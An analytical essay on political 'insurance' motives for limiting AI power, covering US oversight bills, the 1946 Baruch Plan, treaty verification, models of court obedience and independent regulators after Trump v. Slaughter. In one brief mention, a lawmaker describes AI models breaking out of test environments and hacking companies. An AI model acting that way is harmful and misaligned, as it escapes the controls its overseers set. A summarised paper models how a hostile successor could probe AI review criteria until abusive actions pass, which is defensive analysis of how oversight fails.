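The paper suggests rules for weapons, surveillance and general-purpose systems. Congress could cap how much autonomous force one person may command, require several people to authorize its use, and have systems block their own use in certain places. It could require the government's AI to follow the law as well as instructions, and stop agencies from buying data to avoid needing a warrant, a ban the Biden White House opposed in 2024. Agencies would have to keep full logs of their AI use, and software would report suspicious behavior to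 a court or a congressional committee. Congress's audit office would get more capacity to inspect secret programs.

Some of these rules would protect an outgoing party much more than others. Autonomous weapons are now governed by a Pentagon directive that the department could rescind at any time, so putting even the existing rules into statute would help. Requiring two signatures for an attack protects nobody if the president can fire both signatories. The audit office answers to Congress, so a president cannot abolish it, but it can only report what it finds. A court that had to approve searches in advance would come closest to binding oversight.

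Logs of government AI use probably offer a governing party the best trade-off. They place little burden on a government that obeys the law, and if the party loses power, they would help it find out whether its successor was using AI against it. Mexican governors may have accepted freedom of information laws for the same reason. Logs would also expose the incumbent's own conduct, so a government with something to hide would probably resist them.

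Forethought points out that Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and that members can attach new rules to them more easily than pass separate laws. It also expects a Congress controlled by the president's opponents to be more interested in oversight. That seems right for 2027 and 2028, though the interest could fade quickly if a Democrat won the presidency.

The invented numbers from the two-period rule give a threshold for each party before the 2028 election. Republicans control the executive, so a limit on government AI would constrain them immediately. They should accept it if their chance of losing the presidency is above 35 percent. The limit would not constrain Democrats until January 2029, so they should support it unless they are more than about 83 percent sure of winning. With these numbers, both parties should favor the limit in a close race.

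The president may not share his party's interest in binding oversight. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so he cannot lose the 2028 election. In July 2024 the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and presidents can protect their allies by pardoning them before anyone charges them. Biden did this on his last day in office for several relatives and for officials who had angered Trump. Pardons offer much of the personal safety that insurance theory expects leaders to seek from courts, without limiting the president's power. Members of Congress who expect to spend years in opposition need a neutral check more, but they would have to persuade the president to sign the bill or find the votes to override his veto.

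### Public opinion and ideology

Public alarm is a simpler explanation than insurance theory for the bills of late 2026. Jacobs introduced the SAFE AI Act by describing AI models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gives as reasons warnings from AI experts and Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media. The magazine Transformer, which published Hashim and colleagues' comparison, commissioned a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Voters who fear AI companies will reward politicians for restraining them, but a rule about how the Pentagon stores its logs wins few votes. Unlike insurance theory, public opinion therefore explains why the leading bills focus on companies.

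Ideology explains some of the differences between the parties. The administration prefers light regulation, and the Democratic sponsors are comfortable with licenses and liability. Partisanship may matter more. Schneier, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, notes that Vance defended preemption as a way to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Neither motive explains every Republican's position. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to kill the 2025 moratorium, and Maloy has said she wants to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

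Unlike either of these explanations, insurance theory predicts that Republicans in Congress will become more willing to restrict the government's own use of AI as their chances in 2028 get worse. It also predicts that Democrats will lose interest in the same limits if they become sure they will win. The Biden administration's conduct fits the theory only weakly, because the administration knew it might lose and still left nearly all its limits on government AI in documents that the next president could cancel.

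## Would a state that expects to lose its lead accept international control of AI?

An American party that binds itself on AI can count on courts that will outlast the next election. No court has that authority over both the United States and China, so a leading state that wanted protection from a state that later overtook it would have to help create the body that limited it. There is some precedent for this in the settlements that followed major wars, which Ikenberry (2000) studies in *After Victory*. The winner of such a war suddenly has far more power than other states, and it can dominate them, withdraw, or use its advantage to build a lasting order. A lasting order requires some restraint from the winner, because weaker states will not willingly join if it can do as it likes. The winner gives up some gains now in return for rules that may still favor it when it is weaker.

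The United States took this course between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions for managing the world economy. Ikenberry argues that weaker states didn't wait for American power to decline, when they might have got better terms, because they feared domination or abandonment in the meantime. He adds that a larger gap in power made them more eager for an agreement. This suggests that a bargain is possible when the leader worries about the distant future and the weaker states worry about the next few years.

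The 1945 settlement is still a weak precedent for AI. The United States tried to tie other states down while leaving itself as free as possible, so it accepted much less than binding oversight. The most durable part of the order was also between democracies, which Ikenberry thinks can make more credible commitments. He argues that a security guarantee proposed in 1815 failed mainly because the governments involved were undemocratic. China today is more like the Soviet Union in 1945, a rival outside the American order, than like France or Britain.

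### Which states wanted a court above them?

Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* examines how governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950. They had to decide whether every member must accept the jurisdiction of an independent court, and whether individuals could bring cases against their own governments. Moravcsik counts a government as favoring binding enforcement only if it wanted both to be compulsory. All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) favored it. Of the seven long-established democracies, only Belgium did, and it changed its mind late in the talks. Greece and Turkey, where democracy was shaky, were also opposed.

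Moravcsik's explanation is close to insurance theory. The new democracies feared that fascists or communists might govern them next, and foreign judges would make it harder for such a successor to dismantle democracy. Britain and Sweden had little to fear from their successors, so they would have risked having their laws struck down for almost no benefit. Scholars dispute whether the pattern holds beyond postwar Europe. The supporters got less than they wanted, because both provisions became optional.

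The successors in this case were domestic, so it provides little evidence about whether the United States would accept limits in order to restrain China. It does suggest that a government afraid of its own successor might use a treaty, for example on AI surveillance, to limit what that successor could do. Moravcsik also expects dictatorships to oppose such courts, because individuals could keep challenging the way they rule. This is a reason to expect China to resist any agreement that lets outsiders judge how it uses AI at home.

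### The offer to give up the atomic monopoly

The closest technological precedent is from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed to put them under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a State Department report that March, written largely by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every activity with military uses, and license and inspect civilian power plants. It would spread its own plants across several countries so that no state would gain too much by seizing those nearby if the system broke down.

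President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He left most mining and refining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. On paper, the plan placed the strongest state in the world under binding oversight. On June 14, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order of steps.

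| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making, holding and using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a staged process | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Control | An international authority manages dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | Two UN committees under the Security Council |
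| Punishment | Swift penalties, possibly including atomic attack | Whatever each state's own laws provide |
| Security Council veto | Does not apply | Applies |

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining leverage was American ignorance of its scientific progress and uranium supplies. Baruch's plan required it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". According to OSTI's *International Control*, Gromyko instead wanted to discuss measures for ensuring compliance only after the ban was in force, so the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

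The Soviet position later shifted a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, but only within the Security Council system. At the end of December, the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, which effectively ended it.

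Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and inspectors might have found targets for an American attack. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb because their shrinking army could not stop a Soviet invasion of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think only radically different circumstances, such as military parity, could have produced an agreement. Parity would have made it easier to find a bargain that required similar sacrifices from both sides.

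### Did fear of losing the monopoly produce the offer?

American officials disagreed about how long the nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1944, the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. From late 1945, Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

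A rough calculation, not from the literature, shows how much this disagreement should have mattered. Suppose officials value each year 10 percent less than the one before, and see international control as giving up the monopoly now to avoid some fixed harm when it ends. An official who expects the monopoly to last four years gives that harm 5.4 times as much weight as one who expects it to last twenty. The monopoly is also worth only about 39 percent as much to the first official, who expects to lose it sooner. Relative to the value of the monopoly, avoiding the harm is therefore worth about 14 times as much to someone who believes Bush and Conant as to someone who believes Groves.

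The views of these three men fit insurance theory, since Bush and Conant, who expected a short monopoly, wanted control and Groves was skeptical of it. But Bush and Conant also feared an arms race that would endanger everyone, which would have been a reason for control even if the United States had been sure of staying ahead.

The theory explains the official offer less well. By early 1946 Groves had convinced Truman that the monopoly would last a long time. Outsiders could not easily challenge the estimate, because it rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to further concessions, since they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. They seem to have felt little need for insurance and therefore offered very little in exchange for it.

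Officials also had other reasons to support control. The public favored it, and officials could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for control in a cabinet meeting just before he retired, when he could hope for a legacy at little personal risk.

Fear of losing the monopoly also led some Americans, including generals such as Curtis LeMay, to favor using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. A leading state that expects a rival to catch up can try to cripple the rival instead of accepting a limit on itself, an option that a governing party in a functioning democracy does not have.

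### Does the United States or China expect to fall behind?

The United States has a large lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI finds that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. A comparison of two sites can't establish the gap between two countries, but on this evidence China should expect to lose an AI race that ends soon.

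China has better prospects in a longer race. Its best openly available models are some months behind the American frontier. According to TechNode, the Chinese company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that one of its models already handles substantial traffic on Huawei's chips. The use of Huawei's chips is modest evidence, since running a finished model is much easier than training a new one at the frontier.

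Official statements show what states want more than what they expect. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, note that China has declared that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that an American national commission wrote that the United States "must win" the competition. More recently, both countries have acted as if they had something to lose. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk, according to The Record.

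How much American officials want to insure against losing their lead depends heavily on how soon they expect decisive advances in AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. An official who believes this may expect the race to end while the United States is still ahead, and so has little reason for insurance. An official who thinks decisive advances are fifteen years away should be more interested in limits now, because China would have time to build up its chip industry.

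China has the opposite incentives. It should want limits if the race will end soon and prefer to wait if the race will be long. A new forecast that makes one government more interested in a deal may therefore make the other less interested. Both should want a deal when neither is confident of winning, which is also when rivals gain most in Forethought's resource-sharing model.

Unlike the expectation of losing a lead, fear of a shared catastrophe can grow in Washington and Beijing at the same time, and it can keep even the leading state interested in a deal. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that runaway improvement in AI could threaten human survival. One essay is weak evidence of what China's leaders would sign, but a deal now seems more likely to come from this fear than from the United States expecting to lose.

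### When would a leader and a laggard make a deal?

A trailing state that wants protection may still refuse the limits on offer. If the United States and China froze their computing capacity at today's levels, the American lead would become permanent. A common ceiling would let China catch up, but the United States would have to stop expanding while it did. Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that makes an unequal freeze on AI harder to accept. Once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, further bombs add little to its security, so it can accept a smaller arsenal than its rival's. They see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

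Stafford and Trager model another kind of bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard avoids the most dangerous research. The two states do research over many periods, without knowing when breakthroughs will come. Some new technologies cause accidents that harm both, and whichever state first reaches a major milestone gains at the other's expense.

In this model, sharing technology gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Money alone would not work. If the leader paid over time, it would stop once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

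The size of the gap also matters. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded not to compete. If they are worth more and the prize for winning is also high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make an offer. In some conditions the gap must also not be too small, presumably because a laggard that has almost caught up sees too good a chance of winning. It is hard to say where China falls. Judged by its data centers, China is far enough behind for the United States to ignore, but its models are close enough to worry American lawmakers.

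Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although American security guarantees also helped limit their spread. The United States and the Soviet Union already had large arsenals when they negotiated the treaty, so it is better evidence that leading states can restrain other countries than that they will restrain themselves.

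An American government would also find sharing hard to defend. Oppenheimer acknowledged in the 1946 *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that passing on even part of what the United States knew could speed up a rival's bomb program. The House chairs who objected to Chinese models would surely object more strongly to giving American research to Chinese laboratories.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains different views of how dangerous it would be to fall behind. James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. If so, the loser could still deter an invasion. It would have less need for a deal as insurance, but more power to make the winner keep one. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they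 believe, so a state that wrongly expected to be disarmed might attack first.

### What would inspectors have to prove?

The planners of 1946 could build their system around uranium because nobody could make a bomb without nuclear material. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. If a treaty limited the training of the most capable models, inspectors would need to know how many chips each side had, where they were, and whether they were training a new model or serving customers of an old one. Satellite photographs cannot show how chips are being used. Even with a perfect count, inspectors could miss a violation if one side found a way to train a much stronger model on the same number of chips.

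Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why states would resist such inspections. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors looking for one would see much of the other, including military and economic secrets. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about inspectors in 1946. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military systems recognizable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would be easier to check but would not stop anyone from racing to build more capable civilian models.

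The trailing state may need stricter inspections than the leader, although the usual picture is of an open democracy demanding access to a secretive rival. By Epoch AI's figures, a hidden American site the size of Colossus 2 would have as much computing power as about 14 sites like Huawei's. The United States could miss one such Chinese site and still be far ahead, but China would need to find every large American one.

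Stafford and Trager find that a technology-sharing deal can survive imperfect monitoring by either side. They are optimistic partly because a leader that hides its discoveries probably can't profit by turning them into products. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2022, because American developers use unreleased models to speed up their own research. A leader could therefore benefit from a hidden advance long before any customer or inspector saw it.

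## What would make the next holder of power obey?

Neither a national court nor an inspector sent to a rival's data centers can force a government to comply. Judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and those officials usually answer to whoever won the last election. An incumbent that accepts a check as insurance is therefore betting that its successor will also obey that check.

### Why a winner might obey a court it could ignore

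Stephenson explains obedience with a formal model in which two parties repeatedly compete for office and use the court to hold each other to a bargain of mutual restraint.

Suppose the court rules against a policy that the governing party wants. If the party defies the ruling, it gets the policy now. But its rival will then see no reason to obey the court after the next change of government, so the party will lose the court's protection. It should obey if that protection is worth more to it than the policy.

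In a simplified version with invented numbers, two parties want policies that are ten steps apart, and a policy harms each party by the square of its distance from what that party wants. Without a court, the winner of each election gets the policy it wants, and the loser suffers a harm of 100. A court makes the winner move two steps towards the loser's preferred policy, which harms the winner by 4 and reduces the loser's harm to 64.

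In an even race, each party is out of power half the time, when the court saves it 36, and in power half the time, when obeying the court loses it 4, so the court is worth an average of 16 per term. If a party values each term at 90 percent of the one before, all future terms together are worth nine times as much as the current one. A party that defies the court therefore gains 4 now but loses future protection worth nine times 16, or 144.

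More generally, let *m* be the share of the distance between the parties that the court makes the winner give up, *p* the party's chance of losing each later election, and *d* its discount factor. Defiance gains *m*² today and costs *d*/(1 − *d*) × (2*mp* − *m*²) later. The party therefore obeys when

*m* ≤ 2*dp*

| What the court asks of the winner | Discount factor (*d*) | Lowest chance of losing at which a party obeys |
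|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 steps | 0.9 | 11% |
| 5 of 10 steps | 0.9 | 28% |
| 2 of 10 steps | 0.3 | 33% |
| 5 of 10 steps | 0.3 | 83% |

Both parties must pass this test, and their chances of losing add up to 100 percent. The stronger party is the one likely to defect. No court can survive the conditions in the last row.

The example reproduces the conditions in Stephenson's model. Competition must be real, since a party that rarely loses gets little from the court. Rulings must be moderate, which also means fairly even-handed. If the court moved one party five steps and its rival only one, the first party would lose by obeying even if both were equally likely to win. The parties must also care about the future and be risk-averse. The example builds in risk aversion by squaring the distance. If harm rose in proportion to distance instead, an evenly matched party would lose as much in office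 as it gained in opposition, and the court would be worth nothing to it.

Stephenson also ran a preliminary statistical test across countries, which supported the theory: stable political competition was linked to judicial independence. But as in the other studies of competition, the same pattern could arise because divided politicians lack the votes to punish judges.

The bargain also depends on a breach ending it. In practice, courts sometimes recover from being defied, as Taiwan's did after the executive had ignored one of its rulings for twenty years. A party risks less by defying the court now if it expects its rival to obey the court anyway. The parties must also outlast their leaders. A party built around one politician may have no future to protect once that politician retires.

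### If the winner never expects to lose again

If advanced AI gave one side a permanent advantage, that side would no longer need the court's protection. But obedience to the court could break down before anyone had gained that advantage. If both parties knew that the next election would be the last real one, the party in power would gain no later protection by obeying the court now, because whoever won the election would ignore the court.

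Uncertainty about whether an election will be the last does less harm. In the example, a chance that the next winner will rule forever works like a lower discount factor. Two evenly matched parties with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep obeying the two-step court unless they thought each election had more than about a 78 percent chance of being the last. For the five-step court, the limit is about 44 percent. Rivals who merely worry about permanent rule may therefore still respect a modest check, but a demanding one would fail at a lower perceived risk.

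A permanent winner might keep a court for other reasons, since some of the value Whittington sees in an independent court does not depend on elections. In the nineteenth century, for example, the US Congress sometimes granted the same piece of western land to two people, and judges settled the disputes. National courts can also restrain local officials. But a ruler can get both benefits from a court that never protects the opposition.

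Attacking a court can have a high political cost. Whittington notes that Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court is often blamed for splitting his coalition and derailing his legislative program. Malaysia shows that the risk of such a backlash does not always protect a court. Stephenson (2007), in *Judicial Reform in Developing Economies*, recounts that the country seemed more committed to the rule of law than most developing countries until controversial rulings led to a crisis in 1988. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad then forced out the head of the Supreme Court and intimidated the remaining judges. His coalition had governed since independence in 1957 and would not lose a national election until 2018, so it had little need for an independent court to protect it in opposition.

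Stephenson suggests that voters may defend courts mainly when they distrust a government that acts without judicial approval. If so, they may not object when a government defies judges to do something popular.

### Three checks that did not last

The US Judiciary Act of 1801 failed mainly because the check it created was partisan. Whittington describes how the Federalist Party rushed it through Congress as it was losing ground in elections. By the time the act passed, the Federalists had lost the presidency and their majority in the next Congress. The act created 16 circuit judgeships, and President John Adams filled them with Federalists in his last weeks in office.

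Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801 in March 1802, after a Senate vote of 16 to 15, and the judges appointed under it lost their posts despite their life tenure. Congress also postponed the Supreme Court's next session until February 1803. The justices upheld the repeal that year.

Weak competition may have contributed, since the Federalists never won the presidency or either house of Congress again. But Jefferson's victory had been fairly narrow, and his party could not have been sure in 1802 that the Federalists would stay out of power. *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* (Knight and Epstein, 1996) uses game theory to study Jefferson's conflict with Chief Justice John Marshall, and considers both the political environment and Jefferson's view of judicial review. If Jefferson simply disliked strong courts, a more balanced set of judges might not have saved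 the act either.

The independent counsel law failed under intense competition. Congress passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to let an outside prosecutor investigate senior officials. A panel of judges chose the prosecutor, whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The law would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

Republicans let the independent counsel law lapse in 1992, after a long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Congress revived it in 1994 under President Bill Clinton. Kenneth Starr's investigation of Clinton then moved from an old land deal to his relationship with a White House intern, and led to his impeachment. By 1999 both parties had suffered from the law. Starr himself told the Senate not to renew it, and it expired that June.

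The moderation condition failed because a counsel had one target, a large budget and no deadline, and so little pressure to stop. Both parties still expected to lose elections, but each now seemed to think that having such a prosecutor investigate its rivals was not worth facing one itself.

In Mexico, political competition failed to protect the courts. The Supreme Court, which the PRI had strengthened in 1994, blocked several of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's reforms, including changes to electoral law in 2023. His party, Morena, won the presidency in June 2024 by more than 30 points, and its coalition won two-thirds of the lower house. That September, the coalition passed a constitutional amendment, with a defector from the PAN supplying the last vote it needed in the Senate. The amendment replaced appointed judges with elected ones and cut the Supreme Court from eleven justices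 to nine.

In November the justices fell one vote short of the eight they needed to strike down part of the overhaul. Only about 13 percent of voters took part in the first judicial elections in June 2025, and most of the winning justices had links to Morena or its allies.

Morena's leaders said that the old judiciary was corrupt and served the elite. They may have been sincere, and many voters agreed. But a party that expected to be in opposition soon would have had more reason to reform the courts without replacing the whole Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges in a single election. A two-thirds requirement also protects a court only while no side can reach two-thirds, so it tends to fail when one party becomes dominant.

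### Passing review without obeying it

A successor that can learn how to get around a check may not need to repeal it. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Andrew Peterson models this danger for governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. AI outputs are uncertain, so an agency has to turn them into standard criteria and records that lawyers and auditors can review. This creates a boundary between what passes and what gets flagged, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface". A hostile successor inherits this boundary and can study it from inside the government.

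The model has three stages. Legislators and agencies first build safeguards. Officials then decide how widely to use AI and how far to standardize its review, without knowing who will govern next. Finally, a new executive takes over, and with some probability it wants to dismantle the constraints on its power. It can break the law openly or draft many versions of a legally doubtful action and use the ones that pass review.

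As an invented example, suppose a successor can try five versions of an abusive action in each of 20 procedures. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing review and surviving long enough to do damage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If standardized criteria make it easier to learn from each attempt and raise the chance per attempt to 2 percent, the overall chance rises to 87 percent. Limiting the successor to one attempt per procedure would then lower it to 33 percent.

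Standardization can also make open abuse easier to catch, so it can lower total risk at first and raise it later. For example, if a first round of reform cuts the chance of successful open abuse from 60 to 20 percent but raises the chance of successful hidden abuse from 10 to 20 percent, the total risk under a hostile successor falls from 64 to 36 percent by Peterson's formula. If a second round cuts the chance of open abuse only to 15 percent but doubles that of hidden abuse to 40 percent, the total risk rises to 49 percent.

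Better records alone do not cause this reversal. Peterson separates the two parts of such reforms and finds that making decisions easier for outsiders to audit always lowers the risk of hidden abuse, while making the approval criteria more uniform raises it. The danger is that governments often adopt both together. As AI handles more cases, officials run out of time to review the doubtful ones individually, so they rely more on fixed thresholds.

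Peterson also finds that these systems may be hard to undo. Budget pressure could push a government to automate widely during a crisis, and later governments may only partly reverse the automation.

The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often officials exploit review procedures this way. Its main results follow fairly directly from the assumption that uniform criteria help insiders learn. That assumption is plausible, though, and if it is right, Stephenson's bargain is harder to enforce. A party can respond to a rival's breach only if it notices the breach, and a successor that has learned what passes review can break the bargain while appearing to keep it.

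### Can Congress still protect an AI regulator?

For most of the past century, Congress could create agencies whose leaders the president could not dismiss over policy. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that power in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, although the law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

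The justices ruled six to three that this protection violated the Constitution. The majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies, and that the president must control anyone who does so. In the majority's view, this control makes officials accountable to voters through the president. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on.

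An AI regulator that licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power in this sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The decision may also apply to more junior officials, so even a revived independent counsel might be removed without cause.

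The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate ruling that day, the justices found that the administration had not let a Fed governor argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Congressional Research Service reports that the justices upheld the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such history to rely on.

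*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes an agency with perhaps five members and the power to write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein sees a good argument for making the agency independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress still has the authority to do so. As a substitute, the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause.

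No court could enforce that promise, though Sunstein thinks it could still matter. As with obedience in the repeated game, each party might respect the other's appointees because it wanted the same treatment later. But the incumbent president makes the promise, and a defeated party needs protection from the next president, who has promised nothing. The custom would have to survive at least one change of government before anyone could rely on it.

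The Congressional Research Service lists other tools for Congress. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. If the president's party held only a bare majority of the seats, it would then need at least one vote from the other side. The Senate could also refuse to confirm the president's nominees.

These rules are better at preventing misuse than neglect. A president might lack the votes to use an AI commission against a disfavored company, but could leave the commission unable to act by firing enough of its members. An outgoing party that fears a vengeful successor would still get some protection, but one that wants safety rules enforced would get much less.

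Mistakes could also be hard to correct. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that presidents would probably veto bills that reduced their new control over regulators, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to take power back. It would be easier to limit an AI regulator's powers in the law that creates it.

### What each design feature would cost

Delaying when a check on power takes effect can make it more even-handed. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule uses the term "veil of ignorance rules" for rules that make it harder for lawmakers to know who will benefit from their decisions. For example, the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so members cannot be sure of receiving the raise they vote for. If limits on government AI were adopted before a close presidential election but took effect after it, neither party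 would know in advance whether the limits would restrain it or protect it.

Delaying when the rule takes effect helps only while the election result is uncertain, and it affects how the parties write the rule more than whether they obey it. Once the winner takes office, it knows whom the rule restrains. AI may also advance a great deal during the delay, and the winner has time to repeal the rule before it takes effect. This is a problem for the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait. A shorter delay that spans one election would get most of the benefit.

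Splitting appointments between rival parties makes moderate decisions more likely and gives both parties a reason to keep the oversight body, but it can also cause deadlock. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most important actions take four votes. It has often split evenly, and in 2025 departures left it without enough members to act. An AI regulator might have only days to stop a dangerous release, so its members could need the power to order a short pause with fewer votes than a permanent ban would take. After *Slaughter*, a president may also be able to dismiss the other party's appointees.

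The winner is more likely to obey a check with a narrow mandate because it gives up less by obeying. In the example with two parties, the court that requires two steps survives as long as the stronger party has at least an 11 percent chance of losing, while the court that requires five steps needs at least a 28 percent chance. But the five-step court is worth more while it lasts, an average of 25 per term in an even race compared with 16. Rivals who expect to stay evenly matched can sustain a stronger check, whereas those who fear that one side will pull ahead should choose a modest one. A narrow mandate can also become outdated quickly. A body that oversees only government surveillance could not stop a successor from using AI agents to prosecute opponents selectively.

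Several overseers are harder to capture than one. If a successor had an independent 60 percent chance of disabling each of three overseers, the chance of disabling all three would be about 22 percent. If the same president could dismiss the heads of all three, the chance would stay close to 60 percent. Having different people control the overseers therefore matters more than having many overseers. A federal agency, state attorneys general and a congressional audit office would work better than three offices in one department.

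Having several overseers duplicates work and produces conflicting instructions. Each one also adds to the burden on the government or company it reviews, and the total may exceed what the winner will tolerate. The law would also have to let any one overseer stop an action. If a successor needed approval from only one of them, adding overseers would give it more chances to get a favorable answer, as in Peterson's model.

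When competition may disappear, the most valuable feature of oversight is enforcement that does not depend on the winner. A law could let citizens sue agencies that use AI unlawfully, so that no federal official would need to bring the case. State officials could enforce their own laws against developers. Controls on military AI could require approval from people whom the president did not appoint, although *Slaughter* may limit who can hold such a role. These protections would be weak against a ruler who could ignore the courts and the states, so they would work best if they stopped anyone from gaining that much power.

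Jamaica's telephone system shows how such enforcement can succeed but also become too rigid. Stephenson recounts that before 1966 the government regulated the telephone company through licenses that typically lasted 25 years and fixed the company's rate of return. The government could not change the licenses without the company's consent, and independent courts enforced them. Investment was high during this period.

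In 1966 Jamaica switched from licenses to a more flexible commission that set a "fair" return. Judges rarely questioned its decisions, prices fell behind inflation, and investment nearly stopped. The country eventually abolished the commission and went back to licenses.

The comparison suggests that precise promises may be better protection than a regulator with broad discretion when courts will enforce a contract but won't challenge officials. But nobody should lock in detailed rules for AI for 25 years. A few prohibitions, such as one on secretly training government AI to be loyal to one person, could be made very hard to change, while technical standards stayed easy to update. The prohibitions would need careful wording, because a rule that the next holder of power cannot remove is also hard to correct if it turns out to be wrong.
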